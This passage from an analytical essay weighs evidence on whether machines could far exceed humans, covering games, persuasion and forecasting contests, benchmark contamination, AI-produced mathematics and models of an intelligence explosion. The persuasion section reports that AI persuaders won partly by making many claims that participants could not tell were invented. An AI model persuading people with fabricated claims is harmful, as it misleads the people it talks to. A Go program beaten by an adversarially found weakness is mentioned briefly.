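Sceptics argue from these limits that a machine far more intelligent than people might achieve only a little more than they do, if slow experiments, chaos and computational hardness restrict most of what people want to know. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker as objecting to an idea of superintelligence as "perfect omniscience". Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that what it can know depends on observation and experiment.

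Pinker is right that no machine could be omniscient, and Genewein and colleagues say the same, adding that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent either. The definitions of superintelligence require only that a machine far exceed people, who are themselves far from omniscient. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually surpass people. This assumes that the trend won't stop first, which the trend alone can't show. The assumption has some support, at least for tasks where people are far below the known limits.

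The room above human ability isn't large everywhere. Any careful adult already plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Nobody can predict a fair lottery, and a superintelligence could perhaps forecast rain on a particular street a few weeks further ahead than a good meteorologist. There was more room in mathematics and algorithm design, where specialists worked for a quarter of a century under a false hypothesis before AI models, working under the same limits of computation as the specialists, refuted it. There also seems to be plenty of room in designing proteins, computer programs and large schedules, because people search only a tiny part of the possible designs.

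Even where the ceiling is low, a slight advantage can be worth a lot if someone can use it repeatedly. Suppose a trader wins 51 per cent of 10,000 independent bets of £1 each at even odds. The expected profit is £200, with a standard deviation of about £100, so the trader will come out ahead about 98 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that small intellectual advantages compound. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, who they say gained dominance through modest advantages in technology and planning. But smallpox and large armies of local allies were responsible for much of the conquest, which weakens the example.

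General limits rarely settle whether a machine could do a particular task. Genewein and colleagues point out that Landauer's principle and the halting problem don't establish whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Answering those questions requires knowledge of cells or neurons. For some abilities, such as persuading people or judging their character, nobody has a theory of the best possible performance, so the only way to look for room above human ability is to test machines against the people who are best at them.

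## Tests of machines against the best humans

If a machine clearly beats the best people at a task, then the highest possible performance at that task is above human ability. A close result is less informative, because both sides may be near that limit or both may be far below it.

### Ceilings in games

In noughts and crosses, a perfect player never loses but can't beat a careful adult. Checkers is a much harder game, but perfect play turned out to be only a little better than the best human's. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta completed a computer proof that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Marion Tinsley, the champion for much of the late twentieth century, lost only a handful of games in more than forty years. He made so few losing mistakes that even a superintelligence could rarely have beaten him.

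Chess players measure such differences with the Elo system, which converts a gap in ratings into an expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 0.76 per game. An 800-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.99, so the weaker player would get about one point from a hundred games. Suppose a checkers champion drew nine games out of ten against a perfect program and lost the tenth. The program would average 0.55 points a game, which is a lead of only 35 Elo points, and no later program could increase that lead.

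In chess the gap is far larger. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014, while the best programs are rated around 3,600 on their own lists. The two scales are only roughly comparable, since programs get their ratings mostly from games against each other. A better measure of how far people are from perfect play is the handicap a program can give and still win. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), a one-pawn handicap was enough for people to regain the advantage when computers first beat the champion, and it now takes about 2.4 pawns. Three pawns would be about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. The best humans are therefore at least that far from perfect play, even after centuries of study.

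Go can be played much better than the best humans play it. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. The next year AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to none.

Chess suits machines unusually well, because a program can play itself millions of times to get training data. Some readers of a draft of the Astral Codex Ten post raised this as an objection, and it does make chess a poor guide to how easily engineers could build a superhuman machine for some other task. But how the machine learned doesn't affect how far below perfect play the human champions were.

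### A predicted ceiling

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expected this to hold particularly for teams of humans, and especially if they used simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

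Narayanan and Kapoor, as quoted in the 2026 critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, think machines dominate chess because people are slow. In forecasting and some other areas, they think much of the error is irreducible because events are partly random, and that people are already close to that limit. The essay replies that speed was not what held people back in predicting the shapes of proteins, where human methods levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy and AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. This example shows that experts can be far below a limit without knowing it, but not that they are far below it in forecasting or persuasion.

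Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can usefully call AI more intelligent than a person who has AI to help. The critic objects that this is true by definition, because any improvement in the machine also counts as an improvement in the team. Chess again provides a test. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team, and for years he argued that such teams beat the best programs. According to the critic, the person has added nothing since about 2013. When the person adds nothing, the machine is better in a useful sense, because it does just as well alone.

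### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and people persuade, in four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI for typically 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much more each group of human persuaders changed participants' agreement than the control conversations did, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

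| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The humans had a fair chance to prepare. The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, and did about eight hours of paid research. The most persuasive could win £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, and none exceeded the AI average. The largest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same two experiments.

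Forty-three of the debaters then had about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and find out what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. Their effect was 9.7 points, but the improvement on their earlier results could have been due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

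When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The debaters had averaged 54 words a reply and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, whereas the AI had written 294 words in less than a second. Under the limits, it also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which partners were making things up.

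This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is the human weakness, but not their conclusion. Whether the AI's lead counts as superior intelligence depends on the definition. Chalmers's definition doesn't count speed alone, so under it the AI was about as good as a coached debater. The DeepMind test measures only what a system achieves in a given time, so the AI's full lead would count.

The experiments on political opinions don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because people give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy. The fourth experiment comes closer, because participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversations, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the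 canvassers by 6.6 pence.

But giving a few pence to charity is hardly acting against one's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out, in discussing an earlier experiment where people could give up a £20 bonus, that people often donate voluntarily. Their prediction concerns acts such as persuading someone to do something dangerous. The critic cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Those cases suggest that AI can contribute to terrible harm, but they don't compare AI with a trained human manipulator. No ethics committee would approve an experiment that did, so this part of the prediction is untested and may remain so.

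The conversations were also typed and between strangers, and people may be more persuasive face to face or with someone who already trusts them. When the researchers contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. However, some of the models were already old when the experiments ended in May 2026, so the results probably understate what AI can do now.

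### Forecasting

Forecasts can be scored clearly once the events have happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The usual human standard is superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments.

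Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing contest, combines questions generated from data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions.

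"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal", because there may be too little data to reveal a difference. The institute also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate from them to make comparisons with systems that answer new questions today. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the 2024 forecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments show that teams beat individuals. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but its objection is a good one, and it matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was especially about teams.

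Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy the market price. ForecastBench shows entrants this price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the contest's 527 forecasters in August. Among those with enough results to test, 442 did worse on market questions than the price they were given, and none reliably did better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This could mean that everyone is near the limit of possible accuracy, or equally that a price that pools many traders' opinions is hard for any single forecaster to beat.

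Live tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours developing the winner. But the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies calls such results exhibition matches but accepts that AI is now close to the human level. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, found that nobody had tested the claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out leaked answers or statistical noise.

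By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* said that AI equals or beats top human performance at traditional forecasting questions. Conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash, seem harder for AI. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

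Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained people, so even complete parity would be consistent with their prediction. To refute it, AI would have to clearly beat a team with simple tools on geopolitical questions, and nobody has run that contest. Their explanation, that people were already near the limit, is easier to test. AI should level off at about its current performance if they are right and keep improving if they are wrong.

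Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, expects AI to level off. The markets in that study beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports results and 6 per cent on box office receipts. The post on room at the top answers that sports are a special case, because leagues work hard to match teams evenly. Skilled sports forecasting beat treating every question as a coin toss by 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, where the questions are mostly geopolitical, the professionals beat the same baseline by 0.13, so they had already removed three times as much uncertainty as the sports figures suggest is possible.

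The post then guesses roughly where the ceiling is. On a scale where 0 is an average person and 100 is a perfect score, professional superforecasters get about 35 and the best team perhaps 40 to 50. The post uses three analogies with past improvements, one of them the three-pawn gap in chess, to estimate that the best possible AI would score 56, 65 or 85. If a prediction market gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that was going to happen, a forecaster with one of those scores would on average give it 54, 56 or 62 per cent. The post presents these as rough estimates, but they suggest that the best possible forecaster might be valuable without looking superhuman on any single question. If so, forecasting may be one of the tasks at which no machine could "far" exceed people. The definition of superintelligence allows for a few such tasks.

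### What benchmark scores are worth

A machine that wins at chess, Go and debating might still be less capable than people overall. The usual evidence for broader ability is scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Landgrebe and Smith, who believe AGI is impossible because human life is non-ergodic, think such scores prove very little.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software faults that a model has to repair. A repair counts as correct if it passes the software's own tests. In February 2026, when the best models were scoring near 80 per cent, OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent), including tests that rejected working repairs. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, presumably because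 the benchmark and the software were public and had entered the training data, which researchers call contamination.

Of these faults, contamination inflates a model's score, while rejecting working repairs lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith reasonably cite both as reasons to distrust the benchmark, but only contamination suggests that the models are weaker than their scores. They also mention SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that uses private software to avoid contamination. When it came out in 2025, leading models scored about 23 per cent on it and over 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith admit that some of this difference arises because the tasks are harder. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

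Contamination is hard to rule out elsewhere too. In one experiment, researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, and some commercial models could guess what it said, which suggests they had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in all circumstances. Models that mark other models' work tend to favor longer answers and can give higher marks for citations and formatting. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

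They concede that the audits provide no evidence that AGI is impossible, because a faulty test doesn't show that the ability is absent. They also grant that models still make measurable progress on tests designed to resist contamination, and that AI is very effective in software engineering when people review its output carefully.

Finished work is better evidence than a test score, because the AI can't have memorised the answers. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In another project, AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

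### Mathematics that nobody had written

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests with truly new material will show that machines can't "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.) They think experiments with logic puzzles already make this obvious.

Their paper is dated 9 October 2026. Three days earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics,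 noted in November that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check line by line.

The same autumn brought results on much more famous problems. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is defined for complex numbers s with real part greater than 1 by

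ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians can extend to almost all other complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. The positions of those zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out, and many of the best mathematicians had spent years on the question.

An open problem tests a machine against the best humans without a contest, because everyone who has tried to solve it has failed. For the Riemann hypothesis, those who have failed include a whole field of experts over more than a century and a half, so solving it would be at least as demanding as meeting the DeepMind bar, though only in one area.

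The proofs could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found them. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the data contained the methods, and that a new proof is largely a new arrangement of known methods. That is also true of most proofs by people. Machines can therefore cope with new material unless rearranging known methods doesn't count, in which case human mathematicians rarely cope with new material either.

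Landgrebe and Smith have a better defence in their distinction between complex systems and what they call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Mathematics has fixed rules, while their main argument concerns living people in a changing world, so the mathematical results refute their sweeping prediction about token sequences but not that argument. The persuasion experiments are more relevant to it. Landgrebe and Smith give dialogue as a prime example of human behaviour that no machine can reproduce, because the speakers keep changing the context and their intentions. In the experiments, AI systems held thousands of conversations with strangers and were more persuasive than expert debaters. The conversations were short and the topics fixed in advance, so a defender could still point to harder cases, such as a long friendship or a difficult negotiation, but the original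 claim was about dialogue in general.

### Abilities that are still missing

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026), say that AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is "hopeless at others any child can do". Researchers call this uneven profile jagged. Riemer and Peter infer that humans and machines aren't on a single scale, and that it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent.

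A machine that was better at every task would be more intelligent on any reasonable measure, whether or not intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. But when a machine's abilities are uneven, strength in one area is weak evidence of strength in another. Abilities can be uneven even within a single task. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 games out of 15 against KataGo, a program that normally beats any professional. He exploited a weakness that another computer program had found by searching for it. Pelrine slowly encircled a group of KataGo's stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board, which most human players would notice.

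A few gaps in a machine's abilities can matter a great deal in long projects. Suppose a machine is far better than people at 95 per cent of all kinds of task and useless at the other 5 per cent. If a project needs 20 different kinds of task, chosen at random, the chance that the machine can do them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so nearly two-thirds of such projects would still need a person. If the machine were useless at only 1 per cent of tasks, about 18 per cent of projects would need one. A machine that is superhuman at most things may therefore seem much less capable in practice than it is on average, until its last weaknesses disappear.

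A common weakness of AI systems is that they don't learn on the job. Training fixes a language model's internal settings, which don't normally change in use. The model can read notes about earlier work, but it doesn't improve over months of practice as a new employee does. The Week reports that Bostrom compares such systems to a brilliant, extremely well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Landgrebe and Smith argue that much human skill is practical and unconscious, so no training data for it could ever exist. But a system may not need such data where success can be measured, since AlphaGo Zero learned Go without records of human play.

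Practical judgment may also matter less than people think. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who used to believe that a lack of judgment would hold machines back now thinks that people often use judgment only because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take the forecaster a week. For one question, an AI read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. The Hindustan Times article explains that developers can also test and adjust a system using past events, which doesn't work with people because they can't forget what happened. Developers give the system only the information that was available before the event, see how it would have forecast the outcome, change its instructions and try again.

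Another gap is in work that is hard to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a reliable way to tell success from failure, as with a proof or a program that must pass certain tests. Developers can then let a model make millions of attempts and reinforce the ones that succeed. This is much harder for a work of history or a plan for reforming a hospital, where experts disagree about quality and the consequences may take years to appear.

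Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They don't offer the chasm as a proof that superintelligence is impossible. It may be a limit of present training methods, since people somehow learn open-ended work from feedback that is just as slow and unreliable. In that case, it would show at most that present methods can't produce superintelligence.

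The chasm does, however, limit how much one can infer from contests between people and machines. A contest needs a way to score it. Chess has checkmate, forecasts can be checked against events, and researchers can measure persuasion by asking people for their opinion before and after. Contests therefore test the kind of task at which AI does best. Machines could win a long list of them and still be mediocre at everything that is hard to score.

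Open-ended work also includes inventing new concepts. People sometimes argue that a system trained on human writing can't become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that future systems can learn from data about the world itself, and that even a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, working together at machine speed, would far outdo any actual person. Both replies seem right, but machines could still face a kind of abstraction barrier, where they combine existing human concepts faster and better than anyone yet rarely invent ones as new as natural selection or the electric field once were.

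The recent mathematics is some evidence against such a barrier, but it isn't decisive. Solving an old problem sometimes requires a new concept and sometimes only an unexpected combination of old ones, and counting manuscripts doesn't distinguish the two. A clearer test would be to train a model only on texts written before 1900, give it the later measurements, and see whether it could arrive at the theory of relativity. Success would be very strong evidence that machines can form deep new concepts for themselves, but failure would be hard to interpret because much less text survives from that period than present models need.

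### Why the results reveal little about speed

These contests make superintelligence more plausible than philosophical argument alone could. People have repeatedly proved to be well below the ceiling at tasks they had practised intensively, and machines have surpassed them at games, predicting the shapes of proteins, mathematics and typed persuasion. Anyone who thinks machines can't far exceed people in general has to say which remaining abilities are out of reach and why. The best candidates are open-ended work and forming new concepts, but nobody has shown that these gaps in what AI has done are permanent.

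A contest measures how good a machine is on a particular day, not how long it took to get there or how long the next improvement will take. Repeated contests show a rate of progress, but only for that task, and rates differ enormously between tasks. In 1978 the best chess programs still lost to David Levy, an international master who had bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and human partners remained useful to chess programs for about another 16 years. In Go, no program had beaten a professional in an even game until AlphaGo did so in October 2015. By May 2017 it had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world. Machines now beat everyone at both games, but that fact alone doesn't show that this progress took decades in chess and less than two years in Go.

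## How fast the passage could be

Past contests can't show how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, partly because AI may do much of the research by then. Estimates rely instead on models of how AI improves and on measurements at the companies that build it.

### Effort and resistance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reduced the question to a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

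Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. If a laboratory puts in 100 researcher-years a year, and one point on some scale of intelligence requires 50 researcher-years, the system gains two points a year. Doubling the staff or halving the effort required per point would raise that to four.

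While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as laboratories can hire and equip them. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system itself starts to supply most of the effort. After that, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance rises in step with intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount every year, and if resistance rises faster than that, progress slows.

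The ratio is true more or less by definition, so it can't predict anything without numbers for both halves. It also combines the size of each gain with the time each gain takes, and these are worth separating.

### The size of the gains and the time between them

Suppose a machine improves its own design in rounds. In the first round it gets 10 per cent better on some agreed scale, in the next 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Multiplying the gains together gives

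1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21,

so the machine levels off about 21 per cent above where it started. If it gains 10 per cent in every round instead, it passes 100 times its starting level after 49 rounds, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

| | One round a year | One round a week |
|---|---|---|
| Each gain is half the last | Levels off at 21%, with nearly all of it in the first five years | Levels off at 21%, with nearly all of it in the first five weeks |
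| Every gain is 10% | 100-fold after 49 years | 100-fold after 49 weeks |

The size of the gain from each round of improvement determines how far the process goes, and the time each round takes determines how suddenly it happens. A machine could improve very abruptly for a month and still end up nowhere near superintelligence if its gains kept halving, while one with steady gains could take decades to get there.

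Shrinking gains can still compound without limit. This happens if the first round improves a machine by 10 per cent and later rounds improve it by a half of that, a third of that, a quarter of that and so on. But a hundredfold improvement would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ rounds. Even at one round a second, that is more than a hundred times the age of the universe, so nobody could build a machine that much better this way.

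### A growth model for AI research

Bostrom's ratio is hard to use because intelligence has no agreed unit. Researchers have therefore measured software efficiency instead, which doubles when a laboratory can get the same performance from half the computing power. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use this measure to examine what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. They call accelerating progress under those conditions a software intelligence explosion.

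*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes the feedback loop, in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. If efficiency doubles, for example, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, which works against the loop because each doubling takes more work than the one before.

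Which force wins depends on a number called r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If A is efficiency and the AI workforce grows in proportion to it, a simple version of the model is

growth rate of A = c × A / A^(1/r),

where c is a constant. This is Bostrom's ratio again, with the workforce on top and the growing difficulty of research underneath. When r is above one, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and progress speeds up. When r is below one, progress slows. The table shows how much difference r makes if the first doubling takes one month.

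| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 85 years | 87,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 2 years | 14 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and twenty about a million times. In the model, efficiency eventually reaches those levels even if r is 0.5. A low r is therefore evidence against a sudden arrival, but by itself it doesn't limit how good the software can get.

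When r is above one, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which can't happen. With r at 1.2, they would fit into about nine months. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth and note that in finite systems, frictions usually lower the growth rate well before the curve reaches infinity, which gives an S-shape. Because r doesn't determine where the curve flattens, Davidson and Houlden add the distance to the effective limits of software as a separate quantity in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They also add the initial speed-up from putting automated researchers to work. The distance to the limits mostly determines how far an explosion could go, while r and the initial speed-up determine how quickly it gets there.

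To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. The cost of running models of equal ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency doubles roughly every 6 months, both for training and for running models. In other fields, efficiency doubled every 4 to 6 months for language translation, about every 4 months for the game of Go, and every 15 or 16 months for image recognition. For large problems, nearly half of all families of computer algorithms hardly improved over several decades.

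r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If efficiency doubles twice a year while effort doubles once, r is 2. If effort instead doubles three times a year, r is about 0.67. Eth and Davidson measure effort by the number of human researchers and find that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, so r is probably above one. They conclude that the first AI systems able to automate all of AI research could produce far more advanced ones within months.

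The estimate is shaky. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and although much of the probability lies above one, the ranges also extend below it. The paper's explanation is that the data on both inputs and outputs are very poor. Headcount, for example, is a poor measure of input. AI companies gave their researchers far more computing power during the same years, and if that produced some of the progress, effort grew faster than headcount and the true r is lower.

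### More than one loop

Holding the number of chips fixed makes the model simpler, but AI could also help design chips and build the factories that make them. Suppose each doubling of effort produces 0.7 doublings of software efficiency, which is too little for software progress alone to accelerate. If the same doubling of effort also produces 0.5 doublings of hardware, the total is 1.2, and overall progress accelerates.

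Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work this out for a network of research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years if software research is fully automated along with just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The date isn't much of a forecast, because the model is deliberately simple. The more interesting result is that so little automation outside software is enough in the simulation.

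An earlier paper from the research organisation Forethought, *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, gives a rough probability of about 50 per cent that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The loops that seem most likely to work also depend on factories, which take years to build. So someone can be fairly confident that progress will accelerate eventually and still doubt that it will do so within months.

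### Why growth might not last

Thorstad begins his case against sustained growth by arguing that few processes have kept accelerating for long, so anyone who predicts one that will raise intelligence by orders of magnitude needs unusually good evidence. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden arrival, but a much weaker reason to doubt that superintelligence is possible. A hundredfold improvement doesn't need acceleration, since 49 rounds of improvement at a steady 10 per cent each would be enough.

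Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. The best-known evidence comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That sounds fatal to an intelligence explosion, but the growth model already allows for rising difficulty, and what matters is how fast it rises. An 18-fold increase is about 4.2 doublings of effort. Over the same four decades, chip density doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore bought about five doublings of density, so r for chips would be about 5. Progress only kept a steady pace because the number of human researchers grew slowly. If denser chips had somehow supplied the researchers, progress would have sped up. (This assumes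 that twice the density would have meant twice the research, which is generous.)

Thorstad also objects that increases in inputs don't produce equal increases in intelligence. Chess programs gained rating points at a fairly steady rate over decades in which their hardware improved exponentially. A thousandfold gain in software efficiency might likewise make a machine only modestly better at what people care about. The growth model is weakest against this objection, because its unit is efficiency. But a steady gain in rating is less modest than it looks, because under the Elo formula each additional 400 points between two players multiplies the ratio of their expected scores by ten. Linear growth in rating therefore means exponential growth in that ratio. Genewein and colleagues think steady exponential growth in computing power could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth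 or something in between.

Bottlenecks are a more practical worry. Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI this means running experiments on chips. A million automated researchers with no more chips than before might spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists describe this kind of situation with a formula that combines computing power K and research labour L. If the two have equal weight,

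effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose computing power, K, stays at 1 while labour, L, rises from 1 to 1,000. If labour can replace computing power perfectly, effort rises about 500-fold. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and effort rises about 32-fold. If σ is 0.5, effort never doubles, however many researchers there are.

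Nobody has a firm estimate of σ for AI research. Eth and Davidson reply that K is not really fixed, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. This helps if small experiments are a good guide to large models, but much less if the benefits of some ideas appear only at the largest scale, because that scale also grows and each test still takes a lot of compute.

Training time is another obstacle. If every round of improvement needed a three-month training run, 49 rounds would take more than 12 years, no matter how fast the AI researchers could think. Eth and Davidson answer that laboratories could use gains in efficiency to shorten the runs instead of enlarging the models. They could also improve a system without retraining it from scratch, for instance by giving it better tools. Both would help, but a laboratory that uses its gains to shorten runs has less left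 for improving each model.

Research may also be hard to divide. A thousand researchers can try a thousand settings of a program at once, but they can't start an experiment until they have the results its design depends on. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the standard growth models ignore this limit, because they assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. The author still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, though possibly a delayed one.

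Most of these objections concern how long each round of improvement takes. They make it less likely that superintelligence would arrive within weeks of human-level AI. A critic arguing that it will never arrive has to show that the gains from each round dwindle.

### Trends in computing power

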